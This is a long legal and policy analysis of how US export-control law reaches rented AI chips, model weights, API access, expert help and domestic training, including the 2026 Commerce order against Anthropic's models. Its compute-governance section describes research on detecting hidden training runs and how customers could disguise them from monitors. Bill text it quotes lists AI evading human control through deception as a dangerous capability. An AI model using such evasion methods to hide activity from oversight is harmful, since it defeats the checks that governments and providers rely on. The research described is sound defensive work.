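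Under the November 2026 rule, the licence requirement still applies only if someone exports, reexports or transfers the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the rule covers chips destined for data centres "wherever located", but those words describe where the chips will end up. Elsewhere in the rule's introduction, BIS refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres, and its press release mentions only those "in third countries".

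Read literally, the rule seems to make the need for a licence depend on where servers are assembled. Manufacturers in Mexico assemble many of the servers for American data centres, and sending a chip from Taiwan to Mexico is a reexport. A shipper would therefore seem to need a licence to send chips to Mexico if it knows that the finished servers will supply more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company from Texas. Servers assembled in Texas would not need one. BIS can hardly have intended this distinction, and a cloud company could avoid the control by finding its Chinese customer after the chips arrived.

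ECRA's power over the activities of US persons applies inside the United States, because it covers people and companies instead of chips. It covers only activities related to the items listed in the U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President*. That list includes foreign military services, so BIS probably needs no new legislation to forbid American companies to rent chips to any part of the Chinese army. BIS could not use this power to stop ByteDance from training a chatbot, because that is not on the list.

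When the developer downloads its finished model, a file leaves the United States. BIS has a stronger legal basis for controlling that file than one downloaded from Malaysia, because the EAR cover nearly everything in the United States. But the November rule removed the control-list entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes, so most of these downloads need no licence.

Since November, the rule may even have given American cloud companies and their Chinese customers a new reason to move computing into the United States. If BIS refuses an American company a licence to serve a Chinese customer in Johor, the company can offer that customer the same chips in Virginia without seeking permission. The company might hold back for fear of how Congress would react, and the customer might not want to move because American investigators can demand records far more easily from a provider in Virginia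 than from one in Johor.

Few such rentals are public, and no official count exists because no one is required to report them. The best known is ByteDance's reported deal with Oracle. Oracle also hosts the data of TikTok's American users, so some of its work for ByteDance is unrelated to developing AI models.

### Chinese-owned data centres

ECRA does not stop a Chinese company from owning chips that stay in the United States. BIS's 2023 rule on companies with Chinese parents covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If a Chinese group's Delaware company bought H100s from a Texas dealer for a data centre in Texas, nobody would need a licence. The dealer would risk liability only if it knew that the chips would be exported illegally.

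Two other bodies of law cover part of the computing done inside the United States. One governs foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block them. In the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4811*, Congress described export controls as a complement to the rules on foreign investment. A Chinese group that bought an existing data-centre company would face this review, but one that built a new data centre generally would not, unless the site was near a military base or another sensitive place.

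The other source of power is Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019 under the emergency-powers law, IEEPA. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in communications and information technology from companies that foreign adversaries own or control. Alibaba's cloud business, which has offered servers in the United States since 2015, is an obvious candidate for such a ban. Reuters reported in January 2022 that the department was reviewing the business, partly because of how it stored American customers' data.

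That concern is about a Chinese supplier with American customers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order's purpose was to control imports of technology, so it is poorly suited to cases where an American supplier has a Chinese customer. Commerce could perhaps use the order to close a Chinese-owned data centre in Virginia, but it would have much more trouble stopping Oracle from renting chips to ByteDance.

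Lawyers who advise American data centres worry more about break-ins than about customers. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists the controlled chips in these data centres among the reasons foreign adversaries target them. But an adversary that only wants computing power can get it more easily by opening an account and renting it.

RASA would change this, because both versions of the bill would apply to chips inside the United States. However, the House bill covers only foreign persons, and under ECRA's definitions a company incorporated in the United States is not a "foreign person", even if its parent is in Beijing. The Senate bill includes subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but only when the user is outside the United States.

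| Who uses 1,000 H100s in Virginia | November 2026 rule | RASA, House text | RASA, Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Beijing developer rents them from an American cloud company | No licence | Could require one | Could require one |
| A Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary buys them and lets its Beijing parent log in | No licence | Could require one | Probably could, if sharing within a group counts as IaaS |
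| The same subsidiary uses them itself, with all its staff in California | No licence | Only for staff who are foreign nationals | Could not |
| An American company trains its own model | No licence | Only for staff who are foreign nationals | Could not, if all its staff are in the country |

*The RASA columns assume that the Secretary of Commerce has made the necessary finding of risk. The first column assumes that the chips went straight from Taiwan to the United States.*

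### An American company trains its own model

The last row of the table describes how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop much of their AI. Suppose one of them buys 100,000 chips, installs them in Texas and trains a model there for three months. No item leaves the country, so ECRA's power over exports doesn't apply. BIS can't require a licence for the training run, set safety conditions for it or order the company to stop. Its powers to inspect goods and demand records are for enforcing export controls, not for finding out whether a model is dangerous.

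The most promising counter-argument is that training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall under ECRA's power over US persons. That power applies inside the country and includes activities relating to biological weapons, but Congress limited it to activities relating to "specific" weapons and projects. It could therefore cover a company that deliberately trained a model to design a pathogen for a weapons programme. A company training a general-purpose model is not working on any specific weapon, even if it worries that somebody may misuse the model.

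ECRA's statement of policy also counts against a broad reading. Congress wrote that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology, and told the government to avoid harming that leadership when it imposes controls. It said the government may use its export-control powers only to further all the listed objectives. A Secretary who used ECRA to halt an American training run would have to explain how this served American technological leadership. The Supreme Court has also held since 2022 that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance, and licensing AI development would surely be such a decision.

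### Foreign engineers and the deemed-export rule

US export controls usually apply only when something crosses the border. The main exception is the deemed-export rule, which covers releases of controlled technology or source code to foreigners inside the country, other than permanent residents and people with asylum or refugee status. The law treats a release to an Indian engineer as an export to India, so a licence requirement that applies to China may not apply.

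The deemed-export rule leaves much of an AI company's work unrestricted. A foreign engineer can train a model on thousands of H100s without learning how Nvidia designed them, so using the chips does not release their design. Letting the engineer read the company's training code does release source code, but the company needs a licence only if BIS controls that code for the engineer's country, and BIS does not control most training code. The rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, so the engineer can use a compiled program without a licence.

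BIS has also interpreted "release" narrowly. The Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to technology is not necessarily a release. The person has to learn something about the technology itself.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls far more aggressively when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

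The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in Russia, China and a few other countries, which is a strange basis for excluding a Canadian researcher in California. It also cited a section of ECRA that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. That section might help BIS control a new technology before it has a list entry, but only if there is an export, reexport or in-country transfer. The argument that one has occurred is strongest for employees who work directly with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since they can examine the technology itself.

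Even so, the order left Anthropic free to train another model with staff who were citizens or permanent residents. Losing its foreign researchers would have slowed the company badly, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that a control on weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problems that worried the government. The deemed-export rule therefore gives BIS some influence over who does the training, but this is a crude way to make training safer, because a company with no foreign staff could carry on with the same dangerous project.

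Two weeks later, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

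The House version of RASA would give BIS a stronger form of the same power, probably by accident. It would cover an Indian engineer in San Francisco who starts a training run on chips in Virginia, even though the engineer works for an American company and learns nothing about the chips. BIS would not have to show that the company had released any technology. The House could avoid the problem by excluding users inside the United States, as the Senate bill does.

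### Asking developers to report

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act (DPA), rather than export law, to learn what American developers were doing. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the act to tell the Commerce Department to make developers report their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, so that American industry could supply the military.

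BIS began with a compulsory survey of companies on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed to make the reports regular, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A US person would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations
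- acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster, linked by fast networking, that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second

At 16-bit precision, the cluster threshold is equivalent to roughly

$$10^{20} \div (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \approx 101{,}000$$

Biden's order did not specify a precision, so a company that counted 8-bit operations, which are faster, would have reached the computing-cluster threshold with half as many H100s as one that counted 16-bit operations. At 40 per cent of full speed, a cluster at that threshold, measured at 16 bits, performs 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, so the order's two thresholds are consistent. The same cluster is about 130 times as powerful as the one for which a Malaysian operator with Chinese customers has needed a licence since November 2026.

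Companies would have notified BIS every quarter and then had 30 days to answer its detailed questions. These would have covered the training, who owned and held the model's weights, how the company protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. BIS was interested in whether models could help non-state groups make biological weapons, find and exploit flaws in software, influence events by deception, or copy themselves. Owners of large clusters would have reported the clusters' locations and computing power. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that nothing had changed.

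BIS would have learned about a large Chinese-owned data centre in Texas from the cluster reports, because a subsidiary incorporated in the United States is a US person. The separate proposal on customer checks by cloud companies was meant to identify the Chinese customers of an American-owned data centre, which the cluster reports would not have done.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the information would be "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards" of safety and reliability, but it proposed no standards. If a developer had reported that its model gave excellent advice on making a pathogen, BIS would have had no power under the rule to stop the company from training or releasing it. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, Chaudhry (2024) asked in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for fuller reports on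 testing, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of large collections of chips.

### Did the Defense Production Act allow this?

Opponents argued that Biden's order used a law about military supplies to regulate a civilian industry. They had a point about the order's purpose, since the administration presented it to the public mainly as an AI safety measure. BIS replied that the armed forces and their suppliers would increasingly depend on large models, so the government needed to know which companies could build them, how reliable the models were and how easily an enemy could disable them.

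The text of the DPA supports BIS's position more than its history does. The president may obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Act also allows the government to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, though BIS proposed only written reports. Questions about the number, size and location of computing clusters fit this power well, more so than questions about whether a commercial chatbot can copy itself, though BIS tied the latter to the need to prepare for attacks using AI.

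A court might also have accepted a one-time survey of the industry but objected to making companies report every quarter for as long as they build large models. Still, the reporting rule would probably have survived, because the DPA's wording is broad and BIS was only collecting information. That reasoning would not justify requiring a licence for training. Another part of the DPA lets the president allocate materials and facilities to promote national defence, but using it to keep chips away from an AI developer would be a much bolder step than requiring reports.

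No court had to decide the question, because BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the DPA. A separate 2012 order delegates the DPA's information powers to the Commerce Department, so a later president could revive the reports without Congress. California adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a September 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though they do not need the state's permission to train models.

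### Proposals for direct power over training

In early June 2026 the White House chose a voluntary system in which developers let the government review frontier models before release, and disclaimed any mandatory licence, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic. In *License to Model* (2026), HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review is after that order. A company that has seen the government cut off a competitor's best model by letter has a good reason to agree to a review.

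Rozenshtein thinks that the order had a plausible legal framework, but that Congress should set standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further, arguing that US export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI and that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

Some of the pressure for new powers comes from the industry. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. That power would have applied only after the model was built. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* extended the idea to training, though he opposes a general pause. His plan would give the government power to block risky training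 runs, require risk assessments and outside testing, and put evaluators inside the companies. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The move from release to training makes sense if the danger begins before release, when a rule about release does not yet apply. Someone can steal a model as soon as it exists, and a company may give the model access to its internal computers and research long before any customer sees it.

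The first objection to such a power is that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this objection when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. How strong the objection is depends on the threshold. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost some $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can pay for that can also afford a risk assessment. But chips get cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller companies. The requirement to wait would hurt the leading company most, which weakens the claim that the plan protects established companies.

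Political misuse is a more serious worry. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" for AI companies whenever somebody finds a flaw. In June the government acted on a disputed account of how easily users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models also had. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict competing models with similar abilities, and that the Secretary of Defense, already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Amodei wants safeguards against "political favoritism". A statute could require published reasons, equal treatment of similar models and quick court review, none of which Anthropic got in June.

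Officials would also find it hard to know when to use the power. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so they would have to predict its abilities from its size, its data and the behaviour of earlier models. They could instead test it at intervals during training, but they would need staff who understood the results and could act within days. BIS has experience with chips and licences but not with judging half-trained models, and in November it publicly distanced itself from its own rule on remote access. Congress might do better to give the job to another agency.

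Whichever agency Congress chose, a company could avoid a law limited to American soil by installing its chips in Malaysia and running the training from San Francisco. The November rule would require only reports, because the company is American and would be using the chips itself. To prevent this, Congress would have to regulate the company wherever its chips were, as ECRA already does for Americans who help to build missiles.

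## Does the law cover AI services, model weights and expert help?

A Chinese company can benefit from American AI without buying or renting a chip. It can pay to use a finished model online, get a copy of the model's weights, or hire an American engineer to help train its own model. ECRA applies most clearly to the weights, because sending a file abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. The other two are services, over which ECRA gives BIS much less power.

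### Using a model without receiving it

When someone in Beijing sends a question to an American chatbot, the model computes an answer on chips in a data centre and sends back text. Businesses that connect their own software to the same models through an application programming interface (API) get answers the same way. The customer never receives the weights or the source code. BIS's 2014 letter on online storefronts fits this arrangement even better than it fits chip rental, because it concerned customers who ran programs on someone else's server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on that letter and the two before it.

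So it is mostly the AI companies, rather than the law, that keep Chinese users out. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. These restrictions are terms of service, so each company decides whom to exclude and can change its policy without BIS approval. A customer who gets in through a reseller or with a false address mainly risks losing the account.

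Both companies also forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. The main worry is distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this.

Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to a "release" of its technology because users can distill it. The Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. With enough effort, an engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release of the model just because they can be used for distillation. The argument for a release is arguably even weaker for distillation, because it produces new weights instead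 of recovering the original ones.

Rozenshtein suggests that some of a chatbot's answers could be exports. Under the EAR, technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so unpublished instructions for building one might qualify whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote them. This theory could justify controls on particular answers, but it could justify a ban on all foreign access only if the company's filters failed to block those answers. It would not stop most distillation, since replies about algebra or web design aren't necessary for any controlled item.

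### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce nevertheless used an "is informed" letter to require a licence for foreign nationals to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one to cut off access for the rest of the world.

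The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). These are the three kinds of movement that ECRA usually covers. To apply them to people querying a model, Commerce had to treat API access as a release, an approach Mayer Brown calls novel.

The letter had another legal weakness besides relying on a military-intelligence rule limited to a few countries. It also cited ECRA's section on emerging technologies, which is for technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked Commerce whether it had followed that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler,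 told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He was probably right about "is informed" letters in general, but that doesn't explain how Commerce could use the emerging-technologies section.

No court ruled on the order. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government but dropped the case once Commerce lifted the restriction. In return for its removal, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, but set no criteria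 for doing so.

Officials have since used the episode as a warning to other companies. Kessler told the committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to use if they stayed out of the White House's voluntary review of new models. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as "de facto" licensing of AI models under a framework that the administration had not published.

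The government's past limits on encryption exports, which Michael cited as a precedent, are a poor precedent for controlling access because BIS's 2014 letter exempted remote use of some encryption programs.

The order was also badly suited to keeping American AI from China. It applied equally to a Canadian law firm and a Chinese army laboratory, and it did not cover Anthropic's other models. A narrower order may be easier to carry out next time, since Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reports.

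The Treasury might have a better legal basis for stopping an AI service. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, and it could in principle write similar rules for particular Chinese companies. But IEEPA exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, from such rules, and Legion argued in its lawsuit that a model's answers are exempt too. That argument seems plausible when the answer is an essay, but less so when it is a working cyberweapon.

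### Model weights

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why it wanted to control model weights. Developers often publish a model's general design and supporting code, and competitors can work out much of what they keep secret. Producing equally good weights may require a new training run on thousands of chips, but someone who copies the finished weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

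BIS therefore created entry 4E091 for model weights on the Commerce Control List, as part of the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. BIS classified the weights as technology instead of software to make it clear that the deemed-export rule applied, so a company in California could need a licence to give them to a foreign engineer in the same office.

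The entry covered models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. Sending their weights to any country required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and its closest partners. Because storing models abroad could improve service for foreign customers, BIS wanted to let American developers do so, but only under strict security.

BIS exempted all published weights, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Requiring a licence would have achieved little once anyone could download them. The exemption also avoided a dispute with developers such as Meta, though Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was well below the threshold anyway.

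A further exemption covered closed models that were less capable than the best published ones, even if they had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The control would therefore have covered fewer models whenever a better open model appeared. The best open models of late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. Under the rule, a Chinese developer could have freed an American company's older models from control by publishing a stronger one. This makes some sense, since China would gain little from a copy of a model worse than its own.

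The control on weights would also have helped BIS regulate rented computing power. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if they were supplying computing power to help certain foreign customers train a model covered by 4E091. A provider in Virginia could have rented out the chips without a licence, but the customer would have had trouble exporting the finished model's weights to its own country.

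Morrison Foerster notes that BIS never enforced any of this and removed 4E091 in the November 2026 rule. An American developer can now generally send its best model's weights to a data centre in Johor without a licence and without meeting any security standard under export law. It would still need permission to send them to a company on the Entity List, to a heavily sanctioned country or for certain military uses. Commercial self-interest protects the weights better than the law does, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to keep it from competitors. But the company may not spend enough on security to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and licence requirements don't stop theft.

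BIS could restore a control on weights without new legislation, because a file counts as an item and sending it abroad counts as an export. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary entry for items BIS has not yet classified. This control would apply to every model above a published technical limit, which would be fairer than a letter to one company.

### Expert help

Suppose an American engineer moves to Hangzhou to help a Chinese company train a language model. Much of what the engineer knows is in published research, which the EAR do not control. But sharing unpublished know-how from an American employer can be an export of technology, even if the engineer brings no files. This matters most if the new employer is on the Entity List, as the Chinese AI developer Zhipu has been since January 2025. Know-how about training models has no entry on the control list, so sharing it with most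 other Chinese companies generally needs no licence.

The government could control the engineer's work itself only through ECRA's power over US persons. That power applies even when they work in Hangzhou, but it covers only the Act's closed list of weapons and military or intelligence subjects. An engineer clearly needs a licence to tune a model for China's military intelligence service, but not to improve a shopping assistant, even if the same skills would be useful to the army.

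BIS has interpreted ECRA's list broadly before. In October 2022 it told US persons that they needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if all the machines and materials were foreign and outside the EAR. Chipmaking is not on the list, but BIS reasoned that helping Chinese factories make such chips could support weapons of mass destruction.

The notice also meant that an American who repaired equipment in a Chinese memory-chip factory could need a licence without knowing that the work would help a weapons programme. BIS's warning that a type of work carries too great a risk takes the place of that knowledge. American toolmakers quickly withdrew staff from Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later BIS exempted individual Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or friendly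 countries.

BIS could try the same approach with AI. The link between a powerful model and a biological weapon is at least as direct as the link between a memory chip and a nuclear weapon. BIS's May 2025 warning about training applied to US persons only if they knew the model was for weapons or military intelligence. Dropping that condition would extend the controls to the engineer in Hangzhou, at least for the largest models.

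Such a rule could be challenged, because a court might find general help with a chatbot too remote from any "specific" weapon. The same objection applies to the 2022 chipmaking rule, but the affected companies complied instead of suing. That precedent is therefore better evidence of what BIS can do in practice than of what the statute allows.

### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act with John Moolenaar and two Democrats to add AI to the list. WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee* quotes McCaul as saying that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems". Two years later Commerce acted against Anthropic as if it already had that authority.

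The bill as introduced, US Congress' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), would have made three main changes to ECRA:

1. It defined a "covered artificial intelligence system" by what the system could do. The examples were making it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The Secretary of Commerce would have had a year to replace this with a permanent definition.
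2. It let the president control US persons' activities relating to such systems, "wherever located".
3. It let the president require a licence for exporting these systems, for work that may support their development or use, and for services relating to them.

The reference to services would have covered use of a model through an API, and the reference to development would have covered the engineer in Hangzhou. The power over US persons had no exception for work inside the United States, so read literally, it would also have let BIS require licenses for domestic training.

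| Activity | Does it need a licence now? | Could it have needed one under the ENFORCE Act? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company lets a Beijing customer use its model online | Generally no | Yes |
| An American company sends its weights to Beijing | Generally no | Yes |
| An American engineer helps a Beijing developer train a model | Generally no | Yes |
| An American company trains its own model in Texas | No | Yes, read literally |
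| A German engineer in Beijing helps the same developer | Generally no | Generally no |

*The table assumes a model powerful enough for the bill to cover, and no military use or company on the Entity List.*

Unlike 4E091, the bill set no threshold for computing power, so BIS could have controlled a small, dangerous model without also controlling large ones that were not dangerous. But developers would have found it harder to tell whether a model was covered, because they can count operations in advance but cannot be sure what a model will be able to do. The bill also covered systems that someone "could foreseeably" modify to give them a dangerous ability, and systems similar to models that had unexpectedly developed one. A cautious company would have had to assume that nearly every leading model qualified.

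A model would have met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards. In June 2026 Commerce and Anthropic argued about whether Fable's safeguards were good enough, but the answer would not have affected BIS's power to require a licence.

The bill posed the greatest risk to developers who publish their weights. BIS normally has no control over published software, but the bill allowed licence requirements for exporting covered systems "including items that are not subject to control" under ECRA. An American company might therefore have needed permission to post a powerful model online. That would raise a constitutional question, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. The case for protecting weights is weaker, because people exchange ideas by reading source code but not by reading the billions of numbers in a model.

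Supporters could answer that the president "may" use these powers but doesn't have to, and that the Secretary's permanent definition could be much narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) praised the bill for bringing "much-needed clarity" to export controls. The bill would have been clearer than the June order about whether the power existed, but it was no clearer about when the government would use it. It also gave companies no right to reasons or an appeal.

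The committee approved an amended version of the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). That was the last recorded action, according to AIP's *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* (2024), and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its three examples of dangerous abilities reappeared in the Senate version of RASA. But neither version of RASA includes the ENFORCE Act's general power over Americans who help to develop AI, so the engineer in Hangzhou could keep working even if Congress passed RASA.

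## What would control over rented chips mean for governing AI compute?

When BIS licenses the sale of a chip to a Chinese company, it makes its main decision before delivery. It can attach conditions to the licence, but it cannot take the chip back if the buyer ignores them. A rental ends when the provider stops supplying it. If BIS had direct power over access, it could let a Beijing developer rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for three months, require monthly figures on their use, and stop the rental in week six. Heim and Egan similarly write in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a government can choose where a chip goes first but has no direct control over where it goes next, whereas a cloud provider can restrict access by location or jurisdiction.

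Researchers were working on this idea before Congress took it up, and they were often as concerned about dangerous AI models as about China. They call the wider field compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the computing power it needs.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that providers verify customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would adjust this computing threshold as the technology changed, so that the checks affected few other developers. BIS's 2024 proposal for identity checks was much broader, because it covered every foreign customer, however small.

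In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued more broadly for governing AI through chips, which governments can detect, count and withhold.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers do four things: protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, check what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. They considered this more precise than chip export controls because a provider can treat each customer differently and reverse its decisions later. They also wanted the checks to cover American developers.

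The proposal works best if the provider gains more from obeying the government than from pleasing one customer. That is plausible when Microsoft rents chips to a start-up, but doubtful for Megaspeed, whose customer Alibaba appears to have covered the full price of some of the hardware in advance. Heim and colleagues saw the same risk where a developer owns its data centres or has close financial ties to its provider, and suggested inspections, whistleblower schemes and perhaps licences for the providers themselves.

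### What a provider can see

A provider has to know a good deal about its customers just to bill them and keep the machines running. Heim and colleagues used interviews and companies' privacy policies to work out what customer information providers collect and how far a customer could falsify it.

| Information | Does the provider already have it? | What it can reveal | Could a customer falsify it? |
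|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who appears to be renting | Often, with false documents or a front company |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the chips work together, and probably on what kind of job | Partly, at some cost in speed |
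| Activity inside each chip | Some providers do | How much computing the customer really did | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the model is for | The provider normally cannot check |

Billing records alone allow a useful calculation. An H100 performs at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so in 90 days 1,000 of them can perform no more than

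$$1{,}000 \times (1.979 \times 10^{15}) \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. A provider that knows nothing about the customer's code can therefore rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips. The real amount would be much lower. At 40 per cent of full speed in 16-bit arithmetic it would be about 3.1 × 10²⁴, close to what DeepSeek needed for V3. Readings of how busy each chip was would narrow the range.

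The provider can't tell from any of this whether the customer is building a chatbot or a tool for designing viruses. To find out, it would normally have to inspect code or data it has promised not to look at. A technique called confidential computing might help. Some chips, including the H100, can run a program in a sealed area and issue proof of what ran there. In principle, a customer could prove that it had run a particular safety test without showing the provider anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully validated these methods in commercial use.

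*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025) argues that forcing providers to open encrypted data, or to build a way of decrypting it, would raise First and Fourth Amendment problems. Counting chip-hours avoids most of these problems. The constitutional objection is also weaker for a Beijing customer renting chips in Malaysia, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not cover searches of a foreigner's property abroad. The objection would matter much more if the government extended the monitoring to American developers.

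### Telling training from other work

Training and running a model put different loads on the hardware. In training, thousands of chips work in step, and many pause together. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), an engineering review, describes a facility's power use falling from near full towards 20 to 25 per cent within seconds and recovering just as fast. Power use varies more randomly in a data centre that answers users' questions.

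Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether routine chip readings are enough to distinguish training from other work. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, at one-second intervals, without looking at any code or data. Their classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types, was 98.2 per cent accurate.

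They then disguised training by mixing it with other jobs, slowing the chip's clock or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Against the hardest disguises, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. But training involves computing a model's answer to each example and then working backwards to correct the model, and the backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. A customer cannot leave that step out, so hiding it usually means working more slowly or paying for wasted computing.

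An inspector who distrusts the operator might prefer a meter that the operator's software cannot touch. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe to measure the power supply of a single H200 ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a meter on a whole data centre whose operator may be trying to hide its training. It tests its methods on simulated data because the researchers had no real measurements.

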